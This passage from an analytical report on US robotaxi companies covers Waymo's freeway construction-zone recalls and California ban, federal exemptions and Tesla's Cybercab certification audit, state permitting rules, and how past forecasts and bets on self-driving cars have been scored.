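| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand | New software, before the filing |

Waymo reported the first three defects to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the last two. Each November recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars.

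Federal investigators have also looked into individual cases, such as one in which a Waymo passed a school bus on a remote agent's wrong advice. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child, which led to a safety review (Sunil, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones*).

The construction-zone defect matters most for the business, because it led Waymo to restrict freeway driving twice in one year. The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

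Waymo told NHTSA that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave priority to avoiding another freeway hazard and drove through the cones to do so. The new software recognises the zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could help a car that entered one. It recalled 3,871 cars, began the update on 16 June and finished it by 29 June.

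Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Hubbard reports that service resumed at the end of July. The dates could both be right if the first few cars returned in June and ordinary riders in July. Either way, the fix held for only about two months of normal service. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. In the last three, cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

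None of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, as Waymo has emphasised. As with Tesla's clean record, though, the sample is small. Eleven intrusions without a collision are compatible with an almost one-in-four chance that any given intrusion ends in one. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but eleven incidents are too few to show that it's low, and the people at risk are road workers on foot.

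None of the evidence that Waymo is safe covers freeways, where these problems occurred. Waymo's own comparison includes only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles to analyse, and IIHS also excluded freeways. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is therefore good evidence about city driving, but it doesn't show how safely the cars approach a closed lane at 65 miles an hour.

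### Could one crash still end an operator?

Any large fleet will eventually have a serious crash. Waymo has had one for every 90 million miles, and it probably drives about 650,000 miles a day, so it should expect one roughly every four and a half months. Human drivers covering the same distance would have one a week. If Waymo reaches its goal of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and each drives as far as today's cars do, it would have one about every four weeks. Waymo has kept operating after serious crashes, so a single one does not necessarily close an operator.

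Cruise collapsed after its crash in October 2023, but it had two weaknesses that Waymo doesn't share. It had not told regulators everything, and Chen and Shladover's figures show that it was already crashing far more often than human drivers in the same city. Waymo could weigh one serious crash against a record of hundreds of millions of miles. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, made that argument in July, saying that people should judge these cars on "consistent data collected over millions of miles".

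Waymo is most vulnerable to a crash caused by a problem it has already been warned about. If one of its cars killed a road worker in a closed lane, the company would have to explain why it had returned to freeways after two recalls for the same defect, and its record on city streets would not help. Regulators might still let the rest of the service continue. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways but allowed it to keep operating on other streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

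Tesla and Zoox have much less mileage with which to defend their safety records after a serious crash. One such crash in Tesla's 7.9 million driverless miles would put its rate at 0.13 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.21, but the 95% interval would run from almost zero to 0.7. One at Zoox would put its rate at 0.33, with an upper limit near 1.9. Neither company could show that it had been unlucky rather than unsafe, so regulators' decision would depend on how far they trusted its account of what happened. Cruise lost its permit over its account of a crash, and redacting its reports leaves Tesla badly placed to win that trust.

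## Permission to operate: federal, state and city rules

Regulators' trust matters so much because a robotaxi company needs permission from several governments and can lose any of it. NHTSA regulates the vehicle, including its equipment, how it protects people in a crash and when a defect requires a recall. States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads and who may sell rides in them. City governments have to deal with the streets robotaxis block and the ambulances they delay, but in most places where robotaxis operate, cities can't refuse them.

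No federal standard covers how well the software has to drive. In its July 2026 ruling on Zoox's vehicle, NHTSA acknowledged that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The existing standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lamps, and most assume a human driver. A company that automates an ordinary car therefore needs no special federal permission, however many it runs. This applies to Waymo because its cars still have steering wheels and pedals, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* points out. The same is true of most robotaxis on American roads, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The exceptions are Zoox's vehicle and Tesla's Cybercab, and the two companies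 have dealt with the federal standards in opposite ways.

### Zoox's federal exemption

Zoox applied to NHTSA on 22 August 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight safety standards. NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) opened the application to public comment the following March, and the agency granted it at the end of July, eleven months after Zoox applied.

| Standard | Subject | NHTSA's plans for driverless cars |
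|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting | Change proposed |
| 104 | Windscreen wipers and washers | Change proposed |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Change announced |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Change announced |
| 135 | Brakes | Change proposed |
| 201 | Impacts with the car's interior | Change announced |
| 205 | Window glass | General revision under way |
| 208 | Crash protection for occupants | Change announced |

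The law allows exemptions on four grounds. Zoox used the one for vehicles that the standards would keep off the market even though they are at least as safe overall as compliant vehicles. NHTSA also had to find that an exemption would serve the public interest and the aims of federal safety law.

The safety comparison covers the vehicle's equipment. For example, NHTSA asks whether a vehicle without a brake pedal can stop in as short a distance as one with a pedal. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements", according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The comparison does not cover how well the software drives, and NHTSA said it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety from the software when deciding on an exemption.

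Safety campaigners objected to exactly this. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said of Zoox's application that "there really was no data behind the promises", Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports. His complaint is reasonable, but it is aimed at a gap in the law more than at NHTSA's decision. The agency made up for some of the gap through the conditions it attached:

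- Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, and may not sell any of them to the public.
- It must report crashes and also cases where a vehicle stops inappropriately on the road.
- All its remote operators must work in the United States.
- It must publish maps of where the vehicles operate.
- Each vehicle must show riders how to complain to NHTSA, according to Shopifreaks. The vehicles must also avoid thick leaves, as well as fast roads and heavy rain or snow.
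- NHTSA sets the limits on operations through separate documents called "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the software improves. It can also withdraw the exemption altogether.

Several of these conditions govern driving, so NHTSA now has more control over Zoox's software than over Waymo's or Tesla's. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, an arrangement that Zoox's exemption would forbid. Reason, a libertarian magazine, warns that being first will give Zoox the advantages of an incumbent, with oversight designed around its technology. That could happen, but for now Zoox is the most tightly regulated of the three companies.

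Zoox benefited from a rule change that NHTSA made on the same day. Exemptions had covered only vehicles built after the grant, but the agency can now include older ones, so Zoox could charge for rides in vehicles it had already built for free demonstrations. General Motors never got that far with the Origin, its own vehicle without driver controls. It dropped the Origin in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty, according to Transport Topics.

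### Why the Cybercab can carry passengers

The Cybercab has no exemption from federal standards. Tesla declared that the car meets every standard that applies to it, and under US law that was enough to put it on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance government approval, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it has doubts.

NHTSA had doubts and opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service. A week later it issued a Special Order, which requires sworn answers. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the order contained 21 requests and that Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it did not answer fully and truthfully. The maximum penalty is less than a fifth of Tesla's third-quarter profit. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and answered on time. *Tesla Swears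 Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the answer is a single sentence stating that the whole file is confidential.

Tesla's reasoning is therefore secret, but the order gives a good idea of what it might be. In one request, NHTSA asks which standards Tesla thinks do not apply to a car without a driver. On that theory, a rule about a driver's pedal would not apply to a car that nobody can drive. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. The document that opened the audit describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls, which hints at the same possibility. Rivers notes that this approach could break another rule that bars manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment.

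The brake standard is the biggest obstacle for Tesla. It requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," which the Cybercab doesn't have. NHTSA has since proposed to drop that requirement for cars that humans never drive, and it exempted Zoox from part of the same standard. Neither step would have been necessary if the standard didn't apply to driverless cars. The missing accelerator is not an obstacle, because NHTSA told Commercial Carrier Journal that no federal standard requires one. The missing steering wheel may matter less than it seems, since none of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption is specifically about steering.

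Zoox first tried Tesla's approach. In 2022 it certified its own vehicle as compliant, and NHTSA sent it a similar order. The agency opened an audit in March 2023, inspected two vehicles, and in December 2024 gave Zoox a report listing "multiple apparent noncompliances". Zoox then stopped arguing that its vehicle complied and applied for an exemption.

Tesla is probably wrong about the current standards, but it may be right that it can wait for new ones. Zoox's audit took 21 months to produce an inspection report. At that pace Tesla would get its report in June 2028, by which time NHTSA expects to have rewritten the disputed standards. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes this as Tesla's bet. Tesla's Lars Moravy has spoken of "a great relationship" with Morrison. But new standards normally apply only to cars built after they take effect, so Cybercabs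 already on the road would need separate relief.

If NHTSA rejected the certification, Tesla could apply for an exemption and ask for it to cover cars it had already built. An exemption would allow at most 2,500 cars a year, which is 2% of the Cybercab line's annual capacity. The 1,107 Cybercabs that Tesla had listed in Texas by 26 November would use up 44% of one year's allowance. Tesla's plan depends on making the car in very large numbers, so the cap would hurt it far more than the fine.

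### Rewriting the rules in Washington

NHTSA has proposed changes to several of its standards for cars without manual controls. In March 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a display that shows which gear the car is in. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls, but only in vehicles "designed never to be operated by a human". It extended the comment period on the brake proposal by 30 days, to late August. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) advises manufacturers that the existing requirement applies until a final rule takes effect. In September NHTSA said it hoped to finish the changes "in the coming months".

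NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that exemptions for individual vehicles may no longer be necessary once this work is complete. If so, Zoox's cap and Tesla's dispute over new cars would no longer matter.

Standards for the driving itself will take longer. NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for them, and Morrison expects the first by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The government may well go a year or two without requiring driver controls or testing the software that replaces the driver. In June, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme for makers and operators of driverless cars that would have given the agency more information in the meantime. It can still order recalls, but only after something has gone wrong.

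Congress could change more than NHTSA can. The main bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would allow cars without manual controls and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it but said she expected a bipartisan law eventually, according to Smart Cities Dive. A separate draft by the full committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would raise the cap on exempted vehicles from 2,500 a year to 90,000, AlgeriaTech reports.

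Neither idea had got far by the summer. The committee passed a broader vehicle-safety bill without major provisions on autonomous vehicles, and the highway bill's section on them dealt with commercial trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another firm, Covington (2026), called the path to a comprehensive federal law uncertain. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again.

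The companies want different things from such a law. A higher cap would help Zoox, and Tesla if it loses its dispute, but do almost nothing for Waymo. Waymo would gain most from a law that overrode the states, because only state or local rules keep it out of several large cities. Road to Autonomy reports that Waymo doubled its federal lobbying spending to more than $1 million in the second quarter of 2026, and describes a fight with Uber over whether the law should favour networks that mix robotaxis and human drivers.

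### California's two sets of permits

California is the largest market and the hardest to enter, because an operator needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may drive, and the CPUC decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. A company usually goes through these stages:

1. The DMV lets it test cars with a safety driver.
2. The DMV lets it test cars with nobody at the wheel.
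3. The CPUC lets it carry passengers in a pilot programme, first with a driver and then without one. It may not charge fares.
4. The DMV lets it deploy driverless cars commercially.
5. The CPUC lets it charge for driverless rides.

Only Waymo has completed all five. The table gives each company's position in August 2026, as Road to Autonomy describes it.

| Company | DMV | CPUC | Fares for driverless rides |
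|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Commercial deployment | Deployment, 18 counties | Yes |
| Zoox | Driverless testing | Pilot | No |
| WeRide | Driverless testing | Pilot, with and without a driver; no rides for the general public | No |
| Nuro | Driverless testing, up to 45 miles an hour in two counties | Pilot with a driver | No |
| Tensor | Driverless testing | Pilot with a driver | No |
| Tesla | No driverless permit | Limousine-type permit only | No |

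Tesla is allowed to charge for rides in the Bay Area because an employee drives the car. Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director, said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state. The limousine-type permit does not bring Tesla any closer to driverless rides, and the company has yet to complete most of the five stages.

Zoox is much closer, since it needs only the two commercial permits. Its federal exemption helps, because California excuses autonomous vehicles from some equipment rules if they comply with federal ones. Zoox (2025) relied on this when it asked the CPUC to waive a rule that requires drivers to report on the condition of their horn, wipers and mirrors, none of which its vehicle has in the usual form. The same provision could be a problem for the Cybercab, because Tesla would have to show that the car complies with federal rules while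 NHTSA is auditing that claim.

The approval that Waymo won on 14 August for 18 California counties included freeways, rural roads and railway crossings, by day and night and in rain, fog and hail. Three months later, the state barred Waymo from its freeways after the incidents in closed lanes. Road to Autonomy had projected, assuming freeway access, that Waymo would pass two million paid trips a month in California by early 2027, which would require growth of about 31% from September's record.

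### Texas, Nevada, Arizona and Florida

Texas has a much lighter system. Until May 2026, companies could run driverless cars there without a state permit specifically for driverless vehicles. Even under the new authorisation scheme, companies certify their own vehicles, and state law stops cities from adding rules. The scheme requires cars to comply with federal safety standards, so an NHTSA ruling against the Cybercab could also threaten Tesla's permission to operate in Texas, where all its Cybercabs were carrying passengers at the end of November.

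Nevada licenses robotaxi companies individually and limits how many cars each may run. Zoox began there in June 2025 with an interim permit that covered 65 vehicles and allowed only free rides. In July 2026 the state raised Zoox's limit to 100 vehicles and let it charge fares, but Zoox had only about 50 vehicles on the Strip in August, according to *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026).

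In June Tesla asked Nevada for permission to run 5,000 cars, and on 20 August the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) unanimously approved the full number for Tesla's first year. It approved 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari, an Uber subsidiary whose permit probably covers the Motional cars on Uber's app. The state had first given Tesla an interim permit for ten cars, which confined them to an approved corridor along the Strip at no more than 45 miles an hour and required "appropriate human supervision". Gioino had reasonably inferred from this that Nevada would increase Tesla's fleet slowly, as it had Zoox's.

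The approvals came with conditions. Each company has to submit inspection records, insurance and fares before it carries passengers, and give firefighters and police a contact they can reach at any hour. It also needs the state's consent to change its service area. Nevada issues a permit only once a company has met the conditions, and service has to begin within 120 days of the permit. Tesla's deadline is therefore probably later than 19 December 2026, the date that would apply if the state had issued its permit the day after the vote. Tesla had not opened in Las Vegas at the start of that month.

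Arizona and Florida require less. In Arizona, where Waymo began, a company certifies to the state that its cars can obey traffic law and gets a ride-hailing permit to charge fares. Tesla obtained that permit in November 2025, so permitting doesn't explain why it still hasn't opened in Phoenix. Florida has allowed cars with nobody aboard since 2019 and bars cities and counties from regulating them. Tesla's driverless service developed in Texas and Florida in large part because of those states' rules.

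### Where a human still has to be aboard

New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey all require a human operator behind the wheel, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*. None of Waymo's 15 cities is in these states.

New York City let Waymo test eight cars with safety drivers in 2024 and 2025, but the permits expired on 31 March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless services elsewhere in the state but withdrew the plan in February because the legislature would not support it. Boston has been debating its own human-operator ordinance in addition to Massachusetts's rules, and Seattle already has such an ordinance.

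Since 2012, Washington DC has required a driver in the control seat, ready to take over. Waymo had announced that it would open there in 2026, but it does not carry the public in the city.

Places that don't allow driverless services affect the size of the market more than the ranking of the companies in it. No operator may run a driverless service in New York, for example, so none has an advantage there. If the rules changed, Waymo would probably arrive first, because it has already tested on the city's streets and has the longest safety record to support an application.

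### Blocked fire engines, unions and a van from China

San Francisco could complain to the state about the Waymos in its 4 July 2026 traffic jam, as it had after December's power cut, but could not order them off its streets. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, is in a similar position. Its fire department and business-licensing office have to deal with robotaxis, but a spokesperson told Gioino that the county "does not authorize this type of transportation". Airports are the main exception, because local governments often own them. In Las Vegas, operators need the county aviation department's approval to pick up passengers at the terminal, whatever their state permits allow.

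Four days after the San Francisco jam, Morrison wrote an open letter to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders. He told the companies to start fixing it immediately. He called a car's failure to recognise an emergency scene a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that falls short even though nothing has broken. NHTSA can order recalls for unsafe designs, so the phrase was also a warning. Zoox issued a recall later that month because its vehicles might not detect heavy smoke. The letter gave cities some of the help that state law denies them, since a federal recall applies in every city.

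Transport unions opposed both the SELF DRIVE Act and Zoox's exemption, but they have had little success in Washington, where NHTSA granted the exemption. They do better in states and cities. In Massachusetts, for example, the Teamsters have campaigned for rules requiring human operators. Such a rule protects jobs directly because a robotaxi company would still have to pay a wage for every car. It would also remove most of the saving that makes robotaxis worth running, so Waymo has little reason to enter a city that has one.

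Waymo must also satisfy the Commerce Department because its newer van, the Ojai, comes from a Chinese brand. A January 2025 rule bars Chinese-controlled manufacturers from selling internet-connected cars in the United States starting with the 2027 model year. It also bars Chinese software for communications and automated driving from the same year, and Chinese communications hardware from the 2030 model year. Waymo says the van arrives without such equipment and that it fits its own computers, sensors and software in Arizona. That may well satisfy the rule, but the Commerce Department has to agree, and Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio attacked the arrangement at a hearing in February 2026. Hyundai has promised tens of thousands of Ioniq 5s, which Waymo could use instead if the van becomes a liability.

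### How permission shapes the ranking

| Operator | States where it sells driverless rides | Limit on the number of cars | Permission most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Nevada, Tennessee, Texas | No federal limit; 1,000 in Nevada in the first year | Freeways |
| Tesla | Florida, Texas | No federal limit while its certification stands; 5,000 in Nevada in the first year | The Cybercab's certification |
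| Zoox | Nevada | 5,000 nationwide over two years; 100 in Nevada | The federal exemption |

California's permits account for much of Waymo's lead over Tesla. Outside the state, Waymo gave only about 210,000 rides a week in September. Tesla's driverless cars gave perhaps 95,000 a week in November, nearly half as many. The comparison is rough because the estimates are from different months. But if Tesla's service keeps growing, it could overtake Waymo outside California well before it does nationally.

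State rules also limit Zoox more than the federal cap does. Nevada is the only state where it charges for rides, and it may run up to 100 vehicles there. If each gave 21 rides a day, as Waymo's cars do in California, Zoox would sell about 15,000 rides a week, less than 3% of Waymo's total. Zoox will have little use for the 5,000 vehicles its federal exemption allows until it gets a higher limit in Nevada, can charge fares in California or opens a paid service in another state.

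A ruling against the Cybercab would be the worst regulatory setback for Tesla, but it probably wouldn't put Zoox back in second place. Tesla had 734 Model Ys, which have steering wheels and pedals, on the Texas list in mid-November. That is seven times the size of Zoox's whole fleet in July.

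## How forecasts about self-driving companies have been scored

Brooks's forecast runs to the end of 2035, so its final score is nine years away. Many older forecasts about driverless cars have already reached their deadlines. Some were clearly wrong, and the results of others depended on what people meant by words like "driverless" and "launch".

### Company promises since 2017

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about driverless cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks wrote that none had come true, even late. He doesn't count cars that rely on remote helpers, so a more lenient judge might say some predictions came true late, but the record would still be poor.

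| Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover: fully autonomous cars | 2024 | None |
| Waymo: up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | None for the full number | Waymo retired the minivans in 2023; its whole fleet was about 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| Musk: cars that take their owner to a destination without an intervention | 2019 | Owners still have to supervise |
| Musk: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020; about 1,300 by December 2026 |
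| Musk: unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Texas in January 2026; California still has none |
| Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin and 1,000 in the Bay Area | 2025 | About 30 and 120 |

In May 2018, Waymo announced a plan with Fiat Chrysler for up to 62,000 minivans. Nobody could have shown it to be wrong, because "up to 62,000" includes zero. A similar deal that year was for up to 20,000 Jaguars. In May 2025, Waymo had 1,500 of them in service and planned to build 2,000 more, for a total of about 3,500.

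Musk's promises are easier to score because he usually gives a year. DSHR's Blog (2025) lists several, including one from March 2018 that self-driving would cover "essentially all modes of driving" by the end of 2019. Brooks (2025) noted that Musk's promise about Texas and California was the eleventh in eleven years to predict the same milestone for the following year. In December 2025, Sherwood News compared the small fleets in Austin and the Bay Area with Musk's year-end targets. It also reported his claim that Waymo "never really had a chance", which can't be scored because it has no date.

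Musk's delays have become shorter. The million robotaxis he forecast are six years overdue, and Tesla is still 99.9% short of that number. Unsupervised rides in Texas came about three weeks late. Tesla had more than 500 cars on the Texas list, if not in Austin, by mid-November 2026, less than a year after the deadline. A long run of missed dates is good evidence that the next date will slip, but much weaker evidence that the event will never happen.

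### How Brooks marks his own forecasts

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated forecasts and promised to mark them every year until 2050 without changing the original text. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, or not in his lifetime. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens too early, so it is right if the event never happens.

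Brooks's table on cars, which also covers electric and flying ones, has 18 forecasts, and only one gives a year *by* which something will happen. He forecast that a big city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks that forecast is in "grave danger". But "no earlier than" was the riskier side to take in 2018, when companies were promising driverless cars within about three years.

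Five of the 18 forecasts are about taxi services, and the score for one of them depends on whether a car that gets advice from remote staff counts as driverless.

| Brooks's 2018 forecast | No earlier than | If remote help disqualifies a service | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service in one major city with fixed pickup points | 2021 | Right | Right |
| Services in ten major cities | 2025 | Right | Right; Waymo had three cities at the end of 2024 |
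| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
| A service with free choice of pickup and drop-off | 2032 | Still open | Wrong by eight years |
| Services on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Still open | Still open |

The fourth row matters most. In January 2025 Brooks granted that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years before the date he had forecast. He didn't mark the forecast wrong, because he had just created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take much longer but aren't what people had promised.

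He gives three reasons. He says that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human input after being given a destination. Remote staff cost money, which weakens the business case and slows the spread of the service. The companies also don't publish how often their staff step in.

His best reason is that the forecast specified arbitrary pickup and drop-off points, as with Uber, while Waymo chooses where to stop. He mentions this only when describing his experience as a passenger. Waymo has dropped him half a block from his house in the rain, and he had no way to change where it stopped. If he had based his score on this, he would have been applying the forecast as he wrote it.

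The objection is that Brooks changed the test after the event. The 2018 wording doesn't mention remote advice. Brooks says it was implicit that "self-driving" meant Level 4, but the engineering standard that defines Level 4 allows remote advice. He also doesn't say how little help would be acceptable, so a fleet whose cars called for advice once in a million miles could still fail. In mid-2026 he contrasted Waymo with the warehouse robots his company makes, which have no remote operators. But he added that anyone in the warehouse can grab a robot and redirect it, which is also human help.

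In the same post, Brooks relaxed the rule for the 50-city forecast because "the world has changed out from under me". This was generous, since it made the forecast easier to prove wrong. But he left the 2032 forecast unmarked, so "driverless taxi" now has a loose meaning in one row of his table and possibly a strict one in another. If the loose meaning applies to both, he was badly wrong once, on the 2032 forecast, because he had expected a wait of at least 14 years and it took less than seven.

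The 50-city forecast is safe, though his reasoning was out of date when he gave it. He called it 18 months early because he expected Waymo to double to ten cities in 2026, which would require it to quintuple in 2027. Levin had already counted ten Waymo cities in February, and by December there were 15. Waymo therefore tripled in 2026 and would need to slightly more than triple again, which means opening 35 cities in a year after opening ten. Counting Phoenix suburbs such as Mesa and Chandler, which are themselves among the 100 biggest cities, would raise the total but probably leave it well short of 50.

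Brooks's January 2026 remark that a Tesla without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment fares worst. Eight months later, Phillips (2026) reported in *Tesla Just Put Driverless Cybercabs on Austin Streets* that the cars were in service. Brooks could argue that a car whose legality is under federal audit isn't a realistic deployment, but riders had logged hundreds of the cars by late November. The remark was wrong, though he never made it a formal forecast.

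### Bets that carry a probability

Brooks's forecasts have no probabilities, which makes them hard to compare with anyone else's. A forecaster who says "70%" can be scored by the squared distance between the probability and the result, known as the Brier score:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

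In early 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% that April and under 50% by 2018. When the deadline came, only Phoenix clearly qualified, and he conceded.

His 60% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.36. Looking back, he thought that someone with his 2016 evidence should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. But a 10% forecast would have earned a much better score, 0.01. A single result can't show whether a 10% forecast was well judged or lucky, so scoring needs many forecasts.

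Christiano also disputes the common claim that everyone in the field was wildly optimistic. Most experts he spoke to thought 50% was too high, and those who worked on self-driving cars were the most sceptical. He attributes the impression of optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. If he is right, Brooks's chart of executives' promises shows how companies marketed themselves and is weak evidence about the accuracy of informed people's forecasts.

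In a new estimate in July 2023, he gave even odds that a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities by about January 2026. Levin's count reached ten cities in February 2026. Orlando, one of them, isn't among the 50 largest, and services in some of the ten still restricted who could ride, so his threshold was probably reached a few months later. His estimate was close, even though he said he knew nothing beyond the public announcements.

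Crowds have also done well on the size of Tesla's fleet. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will Tesla have a fleet of at least N robotaxis actively operating* (2025), on a site where people trade with play money, gave these odds for the end of 2026:

| Fleet size | Traders' probability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | Reached |
| 500 | 73% | Reached |
| 1,000 | 53% | Depends on the definition |
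| 10,000 | 15% | Almost certainly not |
| 100,000 | 6% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | No |

The five settled rows have an average Brier score of about 0.02. The rows aren't independent, so this is less impressive than five separate successes, but the traders' middle estimate of roughly 1,000 cars was excellent. Within weeks, Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". If that meant a 10% chance of 500 cars, Brooks's forecast scores 0.81, compared with 0.07 for the traders.

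The result of the 1,000-car row may depend on how people interpret "an autonomous ride", the phrase the rules use to define which cars count. The public had spotted more than 1,300 Teslas, but perhaps only 518 to 1,150 of them ran without staff.

Traders did worse on California. *Automated Driving on Polymarket* (Miller, 2026) cites odds of 17% in April that Tesla would launch driverless robotaxis there by 30 June. Polymarket is a site where people bet real money, and odds of 17% mean that a share paying $1 if the launch happened cost about 17 cents. That was much too high, because Tesla had not applied for most of the permits it needed. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, argues that people betting on Tesla worry about whether the technology will work when they should worry about regulators. His rule works less well in Texas and Florida, where regulators were rarely the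 obstacle.

### When the wording decides the winner

Tesla's first Austin rides in June 2025 led to opposite verdicts on whether it had launched a driverless robotaxi service. Polymarket had taken bets on whether it would do so before July. Less than two weeks before the deadline, traders put the chance at 14%, and Musk called the bet a "money-making opportunity", according to Electrek. Tesla started carrying passengers on 22 June, but the rides didn't meet the market's terms because they were by invitation and the service had to be open to all Austin residents, as Fortune (2025) explained. One account had bought 420,000 shares at about 12 cents each, or roughly $50,000. Electrek reported that a Musk fan, probably the account's owner, lost the same amount.

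A Manifold market on the same service required only that ten members of the public whom Tesla hadn't picked use it by the end of August, and its organisers decided Tesla had met this condition. The rules also excluded a backup driver in the driver's seat, but they didn't cover Tesla's safety monitors, who sat in the passenger seat.

Professionals have scored some questions more loosely. The forecasting company Good Judgment ran a contest on vehicle technology that included a question on whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before 1 July 2018. Good Judgment (2018) resolved it "Yes" on 13 March, but Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020, so everyone who had correctly doubted the launch lost points. Another question, on whether General Motors would test an autonomous vehicle in New York City before April 2018, resolved "No" without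 difficulty because it is clear whether a test has taken place on a named city's streets.

Traders have also argued about remote help in Manifold's market *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi*. One called the amount of human help Waymo's cars received "shocking" and assumed that Chinese services used even more. Another replied that Baidu's service was fully autonomous. A participant suggested closing the market and relaxing its definition of "autonomous", saying that nobody could know what they were betting on.

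The bet between the programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack may use a definition too strict for what has happened. Carmack bet that Level 5 cars would be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. A ChatGPT-written review from June 2025, posted on Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, judged Atwood more likely to win but said momentum might shift if driverless services reached more cities and handled bad weather by 2027. The services have since reached many more cities, but all are still Level 4, with limited service areas and weather restrictions. Carmack could lose because the bet requires Level 5, even if people in dozens of cities ride driverless taxis.

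### Bets on Waymo against Tesla

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of Tesla's claims, has a bet with the forecaster Nathan Young on "the progress of Waymo vs Tesla robotaxis". Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities without staking money, has a question on the bet, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025). The question opened on 25 June 2025, three days after Tesla's launch, closes on 31 December 2026 and should resolve on 1 March 2027. With eight forecasters, Marcus's chance of winning was put at 65.6%, Young's at 26.5% and other outcomes at 8%. With 58 forecasters, Marcus was at 89.7% and Young at 8.2%, according to *Longbets series* (Barnett, 2020).

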